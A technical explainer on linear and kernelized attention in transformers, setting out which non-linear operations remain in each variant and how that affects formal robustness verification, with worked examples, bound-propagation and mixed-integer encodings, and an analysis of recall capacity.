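# Linear and kernelized attention in transformers, and how little it helps formal verification

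## Attention, softmax and what it means to verify a network

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or patches of an image), each represented as a vector of numbers. Its characteristic operation, attention, gives each token a new vector that is a weighted average of vectors from across the sequence. In most transformers, a function called softmax sets the weights. Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in some set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot replace the proof.

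Replacing softmax might make it easier to prove things about a transformer, because softmax contains an exponential, which the standard exact methods for neural networks don't handle. One replacement is linear attention, where the weight for a query and a key is the inner product of two feature vectors. Researchers developed it for speed. According to *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025), the computation softmax attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length, and linear attention avoids this but is typically less accurate. Whether linear attention also helps with proofs depends on exactly what softmax attention computes and how the proofs work.

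### What softmax attention computes

An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The names come from looking things up in a table: the head compares a query with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of its value goes into the result. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined it, the output for token $i$ is

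$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, hence the $\sqrt{d_k}$. For a proof it is just a constant.) Say a query scores 0 against one key and 1 against another. The exponentials are 1 and 2.718, their sum is 3.718, and the weights are 0.269 and 0.731. If the two values are the numbers 10 and 20, the output is 17.31.

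Most of this is linear in the input and causes no trouble. Four steps are not:

1. the product of query and key;
2. the exponential;
3. the division by the sum of the exponentials;
4. the product of weight and value.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights that were fixed in training, so these products are linear in the input. In attention, the query and the key both come from the input, so their product is not linear. With one-dimensional tokens and matrices equal to 1, for example, the score of a token $x$ against itself is $x^2$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first robustness verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They described this as a central difficulty, because the dot products, the softmax and the weighted sum all multiply or divide two quantities that both vary with the input. The output at each position also depends on the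 input at every position, so tracking all the dependencies takes a lot of computation.

The rest of a transformer layer consists of a small feedforward network, additions, which are linear, and normalization steps. The feedforward network in the original design uses the activation function $\text{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$. Layer normalization in its usual form divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so division occurs there as well as in attention.

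### The verification problem

A verification problem needs a set of inputs and a property. The set is usually an input box: take one input $x_0$ and let every coordinate move by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. For a classifier, the usual property is that the predicted class stays the same throughout the box. If $f_c$ is the score of the correct class $c$, the margin is

$$h(x)=\min_{k\neq c}\big(f_c(x)-f_k(x)\big),$$

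and the task is to prove that $h(x)>0$ for every $x$ in the box, or else to find an $x$ where it fails, a counterexample. For a transformer that judges the sentiment of a sentence, the box might sit around the vector of one word. If it is wide enough to contain the vectors of that word's synonyms, the proof rules out every attack that swaps in one of them.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to encode any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs as a few extra layers, so that verification reduces to finding the sign of one minimum. The property holds if the minimum over the box is positive, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A proof covers only its own box, so a network with proofs around a thousand test inputs may still misbehave on the next one.

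The proof still holds when someone devises a cleverer attack. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that many defences against adversarial inputs looked successful until somebody devised a new attack. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest.

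That verifier was complete, so given enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Most verifiers that run on larger networks are incomplete but still sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved. Such a verifier computes a verified bound, a number that $h$ provably cannot go below anywhere in the box. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive, in which case the verifier has raised a false alarm. In practice, a complete verifier can also end without an answer if it runs out of time.

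Verifiers can also be unsound in practice, because the theorems assume real numbers and the programs mostly use floating-point arithmetic. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed test cases whose robustness they had proved on paper, ran five leading verifiers on them, and found several numerical-tolerance problems and an implementation bug. In this field, "proved" therefore means proved assuming the tool is correct.

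### Relaxation, bound propagation, branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[-2,2]$. With $t=x_1+x_2$, the two hidden units are $a=\text{ReLU}(t)$ and $b=\text{ReLU}(-t)$. The output is $y=-a-b$, and the property to prove is $y>-5$.

The crudest method pushes intervals through the network. Since $t$ lies in $[-4,4]$, both $a$ and $b$ lie in $[0,4]$, so $y\geq -8$. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the method treats $a$ and $b$ as independent even though both depend on $t$. Reaching $-8$ would require $a=b=4$, and therefore $t=4$ and $t=-4$ at the same time.

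A relaxation does better. It replaces a non-linear operation by simpler constraints that contain all its possible values. If the input $t$ of a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the output $z$ satisfies

$$z\geq 0,\qquad z\geq t,\qquad z\leq \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l},$$

and these three lines enclose a triangle around the bent graph of the function. In the toy network the upper line for $a$ is $t/2+2$, and for $b$ it is $-t/2+2$.

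Bound propagation carries such lines through the whole network, usually backward from the output. Start from $y=-a-b$. Both coefficients are negative, so a lower bound on $y$ calls for upper bounds on $a$ and $b$. Substituting them gives

$$y\;\geq\;-(t/2+2)-(-t/2+2)\;=\;-4.$$

The $t$ terms cancel, leaving a lower bound of $-4$, which is above $-5$ and completes the proof. The input $(2,2)$ gives $y=-4$, so the bound is exact, and the $-3$ that Bunel and colleagues print as the refined lower bound at this point must be a slip. In a larger network, the substitution repeats layer by layer until only a linear function $Ax+c$ of the input remains, and its minimum over the box is $Ax_0-\epsilon\lVert A\rVert_1+c$.

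The cancellation was lucky. Consider a single ReLU with a shortcut around it:

$$h(x)=1+2\,\text{ReLU}(x)-x,\qquad x\in[-2,2].$$

The true minimum is 1, at $x=0$. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the bound needs a line below the ReLU, and the two natural choices are the line 0 and the line $x$. The line 0 gives $h\geq 1-x$ and the line $x$ gives $h\geq 1+x$. Both bounds go down to $-1$, so bound propagation fails to prove the property even though it is true.

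Branch and bound splits the problem and tries again on each piece. Here it cuts the interval at 0. On $[-2,0]$ the ReLU is 0, so $h=1-x\geq 1$. On $[0,2]$ it is $x$, so $h=1+x\geq 1$. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds on the whole interval. In general, the verifier keeps a list of unresolved pieces, splits one, bounds the parts, and discards every part with a positive lower bound. It stops when the list is empty or when it finds an input with a negative margin.

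In this example, a lower line of slope ½ would have given the exact answer without splitting, and some verifiers search for good slopes. The search is much faster than splitting. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, timed these methods on selected small attention models: plain bound propagation took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per trial, bound propagation with optimized slopes took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. But a single line must bound the ReLU over the whole interval, and in a network with many ReLUs there may be no choice of slopes that closes the gap.

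Splitting a ReLU at 0 is exact because each half is linear, so a network with $n$ undecided ReLUs breaks into at most $2^n$ linear pieces and the splitting must end. Splitting the range of an exponential leaves two curved pieces, and a product of two varying quantities also stays nonlinear when split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended branch and bound to multiplication and division, among other operations, in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. They had to choose the splitting points by optimization because 0 has no special status for these operations. Their splits tighten the relaxation but never make it exact.

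### Why ReLU networks have an exact solution

Because a ReLU has just two linear pieces, one yes-or-no choice describes it completely. Tjeng and colleagues give the choice a variable $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, and write $z=\text{ReLU}(t)$, for $l\leq t\leq u$, as

$$z\geq 0,\qquad z\geq t,\qquad z\leq u\,\delta,\qquad z\leq t-l\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

Take $l=-2$ and $u=2$. With $\delta=0$, the constraint $z\leq 2\delta$ forces $z=0$, and then $z\geq t$ allows only $t\leq 0$. With $\delta=1$, the last inequality becomes $z\leq t$, so $z=t$, and $z\geq 0$ allows only $t\geq 0$. These are exactly the two branches of the ReLU. If $\delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1, the same inequalities describe exactly the triangle of the relaxation above.

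Everything else in such a network is linear, so minimizing the margin becomes a mixed-integer linear program, with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. Mature solvers exist for these programs, and they find the true minimum. The problem is still hard in the worst case, since deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, but many ReLUs don't need a $\delta$. If $l\geq 0$ or $u\leq 0$, the unit is linear throughout the box.

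This is why Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, and why the exact method depends heavily on good bounds. On one digit classifier trained to be robust, their solver averaged 3.5 seconds and about two search-tree nodes per image. When they computed $l$ and $u$ over all valid images instead of over the small box around each image, the averages rose to 58 seconds and 650 nodes.

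Logic also gives a cleaner view of the divide. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, translates a ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, the theory of real numbers with addition and comparison, by writing each unit as "either $t\leq 0$ and $z=0$, or $t>0$ and $z=t$". An algorithm can decide every statement in that theory. If the network also contains activations built from exponentials, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, the translation needs the theory of the reals with an exponential function. Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide that theory, and Bollig lists the question as open. Real arithmetic with multiplication but no exponential lies between the two. Tarski proved it decidable, though the general procedure that Bollig cites takes doubly exponential time.

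Softmax attention falls on the wrong side of this line because it contains exponentials. Linear attention with ReLU features would fall in the middle, since it combines products, a division and piecewise linear functions, which makes it attractive to someone who wants proofs. Rezazadeh and Davoodi consider verifiers for feedforward networks practical by now, and they attribute the remaining difficulty with transformers to softmax. If they are right, attention without softmax should come much closer to the ReLU case, where exact answers are available.

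Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead attribute the difficulty to dot products, which they describe as the most frequent non-linear operation in a transformer and one with no counterpart in classic network verification. Linear attention still contains these dot products.

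## Choosing a linear attention and listing the operations it leaves

Linear attention keeps the dot products because its speed comes from rearranging them. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, started from a more general form of attention, in which the exponential is only one way to score how well a key matches a query. Any function $\text{sim}(q,k)$ that never goes negative can take its place, and the output is still a weighted average of the values:

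$$\text{out}_i=\frac{\sum_j \text{sim}(q_i,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_j \text{sim}(q_i,k_j)}.$$

Softmax attention uses the similarity function $\text{sim}(q,k)=\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. Linear attention uses $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ instead, where the feature map $\phi$ turns a query or key into a vector of $C$ numbers, called its features.

### From pairwise weights to two running sums

The query's features appear in every term of both sums, so they can move outside:

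$$\text{out}_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^\top\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top\right)}{\phi(q_i)^\top\left(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\right)}.$$

This step is impractical for the exponential. The exponential equals an inner product of feature vectors, but Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that those vectors are infinitely long. A finite-dimensional $\phi$ therefore either approximates softmax or gives a different kind of attention.

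The sums in brackets no longer contain the query, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every query. When a model generates text, token $i$ may draw only on tokens up to $i$, and the two sums become running sums:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top,\qquad z_i=z_{i-1}+\phi(k_i),\qquad \text{out}_i=\frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

In this recurrent form, the state $S$ is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per coordinate of the values. The vector $z$ is used to compute the normalizer, the number $\phi(q_i)^\top z_i$ in the denominator. Neither $S$ nor $z$ grows in size with the length of the text.

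For 10,000 tokens, with queries, keys, values and features all of length 64, softmax attention needs about 50 million scores, each taking 64 multiplications. Linear attention updates a 64-by-64 state 10,000 times, which takes 41 million multiplications, and reading the state takes another 41 million. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 4,000 times when generating very long sequences.

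Moving $\phi(q_i)$ out of the sum changes only the order of the arithmetic, so in exact arithmetic, any property proved for the pairwise form also holds for the recurrent form. However, a verifier may get much looser bounds from one form than from the other.

### A head small enough to check by hand

The verification arguments need a concrete case, and two stored items are enough for one. Let the feature map be ReLU, applied to each coordinate, and let

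$$q=(1,0),\qquad k_1=(1,0.2),\qquad k_2=(0.2,1),\qquad v_1=1,\qquad v_2=-1.$$

No coordinate is negative, so ReLU leaves all three vectors as they are. The weights are $q\cdot k_1=1$ and $q\cdot k_2=0.2$, the normalizer is $1.2$, and the output is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1+0.2\cdot(-1)}{1.2}=0.667.$$

The recurrent form gives the same output. The state is $(1,0.2)$ after the first token and $(0.8,-0.8)$ after the second, when $z$ is $(1.2,1.2)$. The output is the ratio of their dot products with $q$, which is $0.8/1.2$. Softmax on the same scores, without dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, has unnormalized weights $e^{1}=2.718$ and $e^{0.2}=1.221$ and an output of $0.380$.

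For verification, the input box lets each coordinate of $q$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ move by up to 0.1 in either direction, while the values stay at 1 and −1. Only the second coordinate of $q$, which then runs from −0.1 to 0.1, can cross zero, so the box contains one undecided ReLU. The example is easier than a real head because its values are constants, which makes the product of weight and value linear in the weight. It is also harder, because it treats the six coordinates as independent, whereas a real head computes queries and keys from the same tokens, so they move together.

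### Feature maps

The choice of $\phi$ determines whether the exponential is gone. The table below lists the main options and the output of each on the example. The scores in the last column come from Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2024). *The Hedgehog & the Porcupine* starts with BERT, a language model, already trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, replaces its softmax attention with a linear one, and trains it further. The score is the correlation between the model's judgments and the right answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

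| Feature map | $\phi(x)$, coordinate by coordinate unless noted | Output on the example | Score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax) | – | 0.380 | 58.8 |
| ReLU | $\max(x,0)$ | 0.667 | 39.5 |
| Learned ReLU map | $\max(W^\top x+b,\,0)$ | depends on $W$, $b$ | 56.9 |
| ELU+1 | $x+1$ if $x>0$, otherwise $e^{x}$ | 0.083 | 28.1 |
| Random positive features (Performer) | $\exp\!\big(z_m\cdot x/d^{1/4}-\lVert x\rVert^2/(2\sqrt d)\big)$ for random $z_m$ | near the softmax value with many features | 24.7 |
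| Second-order Taylor | all of $1$, $x_i$ and $x_ix_j/\sqrt2$ | 0.344 | 58.4 |
| Hedgehog | $\exp(W^\top x+b)$ | depends on $W$, $b$ | 59.2 |

ReLU is the simplest for a verifier because it is piecewise linear, but the normalizer can be zero. A query such as $(-1,-1)$ has features $(0,0)$, so every weight is zero and the output is $0/0$. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, list $\text{ReLU}(x)+\epsilon$ with a small positive $\epsilon$ as a remedy. Every weight is then at least $C\epsilon^2$, so the normalizer can't be zero, though it can still be very small.

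Katharopoulos and colleagues were concerned instead that ReLU's zero gradient for negative inputs can stall training, so they chose ELU+1. This function is a straight line for positive inputs and an exponential for negative ones. In the example it turns $q$ into $(2,1)$, $k_1$ into $(2,1.2)$ and $k_2$ into $(1.2,2)$, so the weights become 5.2 and 4.4 and the two values nearly cancel. ELU+1 is the map from the original paper and a common baseline, but it leaves an exponential in the network for each negative coordinate. This exponential is milder than the one in softmax because it acts on one coordinate at a time and its value lies between 0 and 1. An exact method for piecewise linear networks still cannot represent it.

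Performer aims at softmax itself. Nishikawa, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom for Linear Attention*, describe the idea as writing the softmax exponential as an average over random vectors $z$:

$$\exp\!\big(q\cdot k/\sqrt d\big)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\phi(q;z)\,\phi(k;z)\big],$$

with the $\phi$ in the table. A program draws $M$ such vectors and averages over them. Once they are frozen they are constants, and a proof covers only that draw. The exponent contains a product, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, as well as a linear term. For the query this part cancels, since it scales every weight by the same factor and so drops out when the normalizer divides. For the keys it stays. An older construction, random Fourier features, uses sines and cosines instead, and Nishikawa and colleagues note that their negative values make training unstable. For verification they are worse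 still, because a sum of weights with mixed signs can pass through zero.

The Taylor map replaces the exponential by the first terms of its series:

$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=1+s+\tfrac{s^2}{2},\qquad s=q\cdot k.$$

The weight no longer contains an exponential and is never below ½, so the normalizer is at least half the number of tokens and the division is always safe. The polynomial is symmetric about its minimum at $s=-1$, so a score of −3 gets the same weight as a score of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores in their BERT model stayed in the range where the weight rises with the score.

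The drawback is the number of features, $1+d+d^2$ for vectors of length $d$. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) reduce it in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* by first projecting queries and keys down to 16 coordinates, which leaves 153 distinct features. A verifier that works with the pairwise form needs only the score and its square, so it can avoid the long feature vector.

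Ghriss and Chakraborty study an even simpler polynomial, $\phi(u)=uu^\top$, for which the weight is $(u\cdot v)^2$. They apply it to vectors of length 1, so the network has to divide each query and key by its length first. The two keys in the example have the same length, and the output is $0.923$. If a query is at right angles to every key, the normalizer is zero.

Hedgehog learns its feature map. Zhang and colleagues train $W$ and $b$ so that the resulting weights match those of softmax. Because queries and keys share the same $W$ and $b$, the weight equals

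$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=\sum_m \exp\!\big(w_m\cdot(q+k)+2b_m\big),$$

so the query and the key enter only through their sum. The product of query and key has vanished, and a verifier has a sum of exponentials of linear functions in its place. It is an odd trade: Hedgehog keeps the operation that linear attention promised to remove and loses one that it usually keeps.

The learned ReLU map deserves more consideration from anyone who wants proofs. Zhang and colleagues used it as a control to see how much of Hedgehog's success came from the exponential. When trained to match softmax weights, as Hedgehog is, it scored 56.9 on the grammar task, against 43.6 without that training. Over eight language tasks it recovered 93.5% of BERT's performance, against 88.9% without the training and 99.3% for Hedgehog. The training accounted for most of the improvement on the grammar task, but over all eight tasks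 the exponential added slightly more (5.8 points) than the training (4.6). These are classifiers of modest size, and the result may not carry over to large language models, but it suggests that a piecewise linear map loses less performance than the first rows of the table imply.

(cosFormer, another frequent baseline, combines ReLU features with a cosine. The cosine depends only on the distance between two tokens, so for a verifier it is a constant.)

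### Dropping the normalizer

Removing the division would eliminate one of the remaining operations, and there is also a training reason to remove it. Let $p=s/D$ be one token's share of the attention, where $s$ is its weight and $D$ the normalizer. Then $p$ changes with $s$ at the rate $(1-p)/D$, which has no upper limit as $D$ shrinks. In the example, this rate is 0.14 for the first key. If both weights were a hundred times smaller, the output would still be 0.667, but the rate would be 14. For softmax, the rate with respect to the score never exceeds ¼. Qin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, attribute the unstable training of linear attention to this unbounded rate.

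Their experiment also shows that simply deleting the division fails. They trained small language models with ELU+1 features and measured perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens among which the model is still undecided. With the normalizer it was 4.98. Without it, it was 797. Their fix applies RMSNorm to the output instead:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(o)=\frac{o}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(o_m^2)+\epsilon}},$$

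which brought perplexity to 4.94. The network then no longer divides by a sum of weights, but it squares the output, takes a root and divides by that. A verifier gains little.

Ghriss and Chakraborty give a reason to keep the original division. When all weights are non-negative, the normalized output after token $t$ is a mixture of the previous output and the new value:

$$\text{out}_t=\frac{D_{t-1}}{D_t}\,\text{out}_{t-1}+\frac{D_t-D_{t-1}}{D_t}\,v_t,$$

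for a fixed query. In the example $D_1=1$ and $D_2=1.2$, so the output is $0.833\cdot 1+0.167\cdot(-1)=0.667$. The two fractions are non-negative and add up to 1, so the output can never leave the range of the values. Unnormalized linear attention has no such guarantee.

### Gates and the delta rule

Most recent designs drop the normalizer, read the state directly as $S_t^\top q_t$, and change how the state is updated. Plain linear attention only adds to its state, so old items stay and interfere with new ones. The newer update rules let the model forget or overwrite them. Below, $k_t$ is the key after the feature map.

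The simplest change is decay. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) multiplies each row of the state by a factor between 0 and 1 before the new write:

$$S_t=\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top.$$

The network computes the factors $\alpha_t$, called gates, from the current token. In the example, halving the state before the second write gives $(0.3,-0.9)$, and $q$ reads 0.3 instead of the 0.8 it reads from the additive state.

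The delta rule overwrites selectively. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, introduced it to linear attention, after showing that linear attention is equivalent to a kind of network from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another. Before storing a value under a key, the model looks up what the state already returns for that key, and stores only the difference:

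$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\big(v_t-S_{t-1}^\top k_t\big)^\top=(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^\top.$$

The gate $\beta_t$ sets how much of the correction to apply. With $\beta_t=1$ in the example, the state after the first token is $(1,0.2)$, which returns 0.4 for $k_2$. The target is −1, so the correction is −1.4, and the new state is $(0.72,-1.2)$. Looking up $k_2$ now returns −1.056, much closer to −1 than the additive state's −0.64. It would return exactly −1 if $k_2$ had length 1, which is why DeltaNet networks, which use this update, normalize their keys.

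Later designs combine the two ideas:

- **Gated DeltaNet**, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), decays the whole state by a single factor and then applies the delta rule: $S_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$.
- **Kimi Delta Attention**, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced, gives every row its own decay: $S_t=(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top$.
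- **Gated DeltaNet-2**, by Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, splits $\beta_t$ into two vectors of gates, $b_t$ for erasing and $w_t$ for writing: $S_t=\big(I-k_t(b_t\odot k_t)^\top\big)\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1}+k_t(w_t\odot v_t)^\top$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) argues that all of these methods still erase at the key they are about to write to, so an outdated item stored under another key stays in place. It uses a separate address for erasing.

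Each of these changes adds products for a verifier to handle. In the additive state, each entry is a sum of terms with two factors, one from a key and one from a value, however long the text. Under the delta rule, every later token multiplies the first token's contribution by three more factors, the gate and two key coordinates. After 100 tokens, that term is a product of 300 quantities that may all vary with the input. Bounds on the recurrence must account for this growth.

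The gates also bring the exponential back. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute theirs as

$$b_t=\sigma(W_bx_t),\qquad w_t=\sigma(W_wx_t),\qquad \alpha_t=\exp\!\big(-e^{a}\odot\ln(1+e^{u_t})\big),\qquad u_t=W_fx_t+\delta,$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid and $a$ and $\delta$ are learned constants. The last formula looks worse than it is. It simplifies to $(1+e^{u_t})^{-c}$ with the constant $c=e^{a}$, so each decay factor is a smooth curve in one linear combination of the inputs, and for $c=1$ it is just a reversed sigmoid. A verifier can relax such a curve between straight lines, much as it relaxes a ReLU. But the network has lost its place among the systems that real arithmetic without an exponential can describe. Nothing in the update rules requires a sigmoid here. A straight line clipped at 0 and 1 would also produce a usable gate, though it might train less well.

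### The block around the update

Published update rules understate what a network computes. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues line up the competing rules side by side, they leave out normalizers, feature maps and output gates for readability. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, spell out the surrounding layer that they used for every architecture in their comparison, following the convention of Gated DeltaNet. For each token it computes

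$$q_t=\text{Norm}\big(\text{SiLU}(\text{conv}(W_qx)_t)\big),\qquad k_t=\text{Norm}\big(\text{SiLU}(\text{conv}(W_kx)_t)\big),\qquad v_t=\text{SiLU}\big(\text{conv}(W_vx)_t\big),$$

passes these to the update rule, and turns the result $o_t$ into

$$W_o\big[\text{RMSNorm}(o_t)\odot\text{SiLU}(W_gx_t)\big].$$

The convolution mixes each token with the three before it and is linear, but the other operations are not. SiLU is $t\cdot\sigma(t)$, which contains an exponential. Norm divides a vector by a quantity that depends on the input, and the last line multiplies two varying quantities. The update rule of purely additive linear attention has no exponential or division, but this layer adds both. The layer normalizes three vectors per token (the query, the key and the output), whereas the attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues divides once per token.

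Models include these extras because they improve performance. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) trained models of 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and got the lowest validation loss from Kimi Delta Attention. Using 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their own Gated DeltaNet-2 outperformed it. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists Kimi Delta Attention among the components of Kimi K3, which he called the biggest open-weight model at the time.

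### What remains for a verifier

The table below lists the operations that vary with the input and are not linear. The rows from gated linear attention down assume the layer that Lindqvist and Orvieto describe.

| Variant | Exponential or cosine in the features | Products of varying quantities | Normalizer | Gates | Other normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, for comparison | exponential of the score | query × key; weight × value | yes, always positive | none | none |
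| ReLU, fixed or learned | none | query × key features; weight × value | yes, can be 0 | none | none |
| ReLU+ε | none | as for ReLU | yes, positive but possibly tiny | none | none |
| Second-order Taylor | none | query × key; score squared; weight × value | yes, at least ½ per token | none | none |
| Squared inner product | none | query × key; score squared; weight × value | yes, can be 0 | none | lengths of query and key |
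| ELU+1 | exponential of negative inputs | as for ReLU | yes, always positive | none | none |
| Random positive features | exponential | as for ReLU, plus squared length of key | yes, always positive | none | none |
| Random Fourier features | sine and cosine, plus exponential of squared length | as for random positive features | yes, can be 0 or negative | none | none |
| Hedgehog | exponential | products of exponentials, which merge into one; weight × value | yes, always positive | none | none |
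| ELU+1 with RMSNorm | exponential of negative inputs | as for ReLU | dropped | none | RMSNorm on output |
| Gated linear attention | SiLU | as for ReLU, plus decay at every step | dropped | decay per row; output | query, key, output |
| DeltaNet | SiLU | as for ReLU, plus three factors per later token | dropped | correction; output | query, key, output |
| Gated DeltaNet | SiLU | as for DeltaNet, plus decay | dropped | decay, correction; output | query, key, output |
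| Kimi Delta Attention | SiLU | as for DeltaNet, plus decay | dropped | decay per row, correction; output | query, key, output |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | SiLU | as for DeltaNet, plus decay; gate × value | dropped | decay, erase and write vectors; output | query, key, output |

In the table, only the ReLU, Taylor and squared-product variants avoid exponentials. All three still need a normalizer, and every variant in the table still multiplies weights by values. Choosing one of the three therefore removes only the exponential from the four non-linear steps in softmax attention. Of the three, ReLU has the simplest weights and Taylor has the safest division. If quality matters, the learned ReLU map is probably the best compromise, though its normalizer needs checking for every input box.

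Choosing a linear attention does not change the operations in the feedforward layers. The models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained alternate attention with SwiGLU feedforward layers, which multiply one linear function of the input by the SiLU of another. Someone who replaces softmax to prove things about the network would also have to go back to plain ReLU feedforward layers, or each SwiGLU layer would reintroduce an exponential and a bilinear term.

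## Why linear attention confuses stored items

Removing the exponential weakens associative recall, the ability to return the value that came with a given key earlier in the sequence. Linear attention adds every item into one state, so the values of items whose keys overlap come back mixed.

### What a read returns

After $n$ tokens the state is the sum $S=\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top$. The easiest test of recall is to read it with one of the stored keys. Without the normalizer, key $k_i$ returns

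$$\phi(k_i)^\top S=\lVert\phi(k_i)\rVert^2\,v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)\big)\,v_j.$$

The first term is the wanted value. The second term is interference from every other value, each scaled by how much its key's features overlap with those of $k_i$. The normalizer divides both terms by the same number, so it changes the size of the answer but not the proportions of the mixture.

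In the small head, reading with $k_1=(1,0.2)$ gives $1.04\cdot 1+0.4\cdot(-1)=0.64$. The normalizer is $1.44$, so the output is $0.444$, although the stored value is 1. Before the second token arrived, the same read returned exactly 1. *LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) calls this kind of damage a memory collision and measures it by the distance between a stored value and what its own key returns. Here that distance goes from 0 to 0.556. In the paper's measurements, the first few pairs likewise had small errors when they entered the state, and later writes corrupted them.

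Softmax does worse on these numbers, with scores of 1.04 and 0.4 and an output of 0.309. But multiplying the query by 10 raises the softmax scores to 10.4 and 4, and the output to 0.997. With ReLU features, both weights and the normalizer grow tenfold, so the output stays at 0.444. Training can therefore sharpen softmax attention by making queries longer, which doesn't work for attention with ReLU features.

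A query that differs from a key can retrieve that key's value more accurately than the key itself. Without ReLU, the query $(1,-0.2)$ would return the first value exactly, because it is orthogonal to $k_2$. ReLU turns the $-0.2$ into 0, so the query becomes $(1,0)$ and the output is 0.667, as in the original example. With these two keys and ReLU features, no query gives an output closer to 1.

### At most one item per feature

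Suppose a head must return each of $n$ values exactly, with the keys serving as their own queries. The interference vanishes for all possible values only when the features of different keys are orthogonal. Schlag and colleagues derive the capacity limit from this condition. A space with $C$ features has room for at most $C$ orthogonal vectors, so the head can recall at most $C$ items without error.

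The rank of the attention matrix gives the same limit when queries and keys differ. Put the weights in a matrix $A$ with one row per query and one column per key. Then

$$A=D^{-1}\,\Phi_Q\,\Phi_K^\top,$$

where $\Phi_Q$ and $\Phi_K$ hold one feature vector per row and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the normalizers. Both feature matrices have only $C$ columns, so the rank of $A$ is at most $C$. One-to-one lookup needs the identity matrix (up to the order of the items), which has rank $n$. Hence $n\leq C$.

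Softmax avoids this limit because it applies the exponential to each score separately, which can raise the rank. Suppose 100 keys are spaced evenly around a circle, so each has only two coordinates. Every key scores highest with itself, so a long enough query pointing in a key's direction puts nearly all the weight on that key. Neighbouring keys are so close that the right key must score about 5,000 to beat them by 10, but softmax can still look up all 100 items, while linear attention with two features can look up only two.

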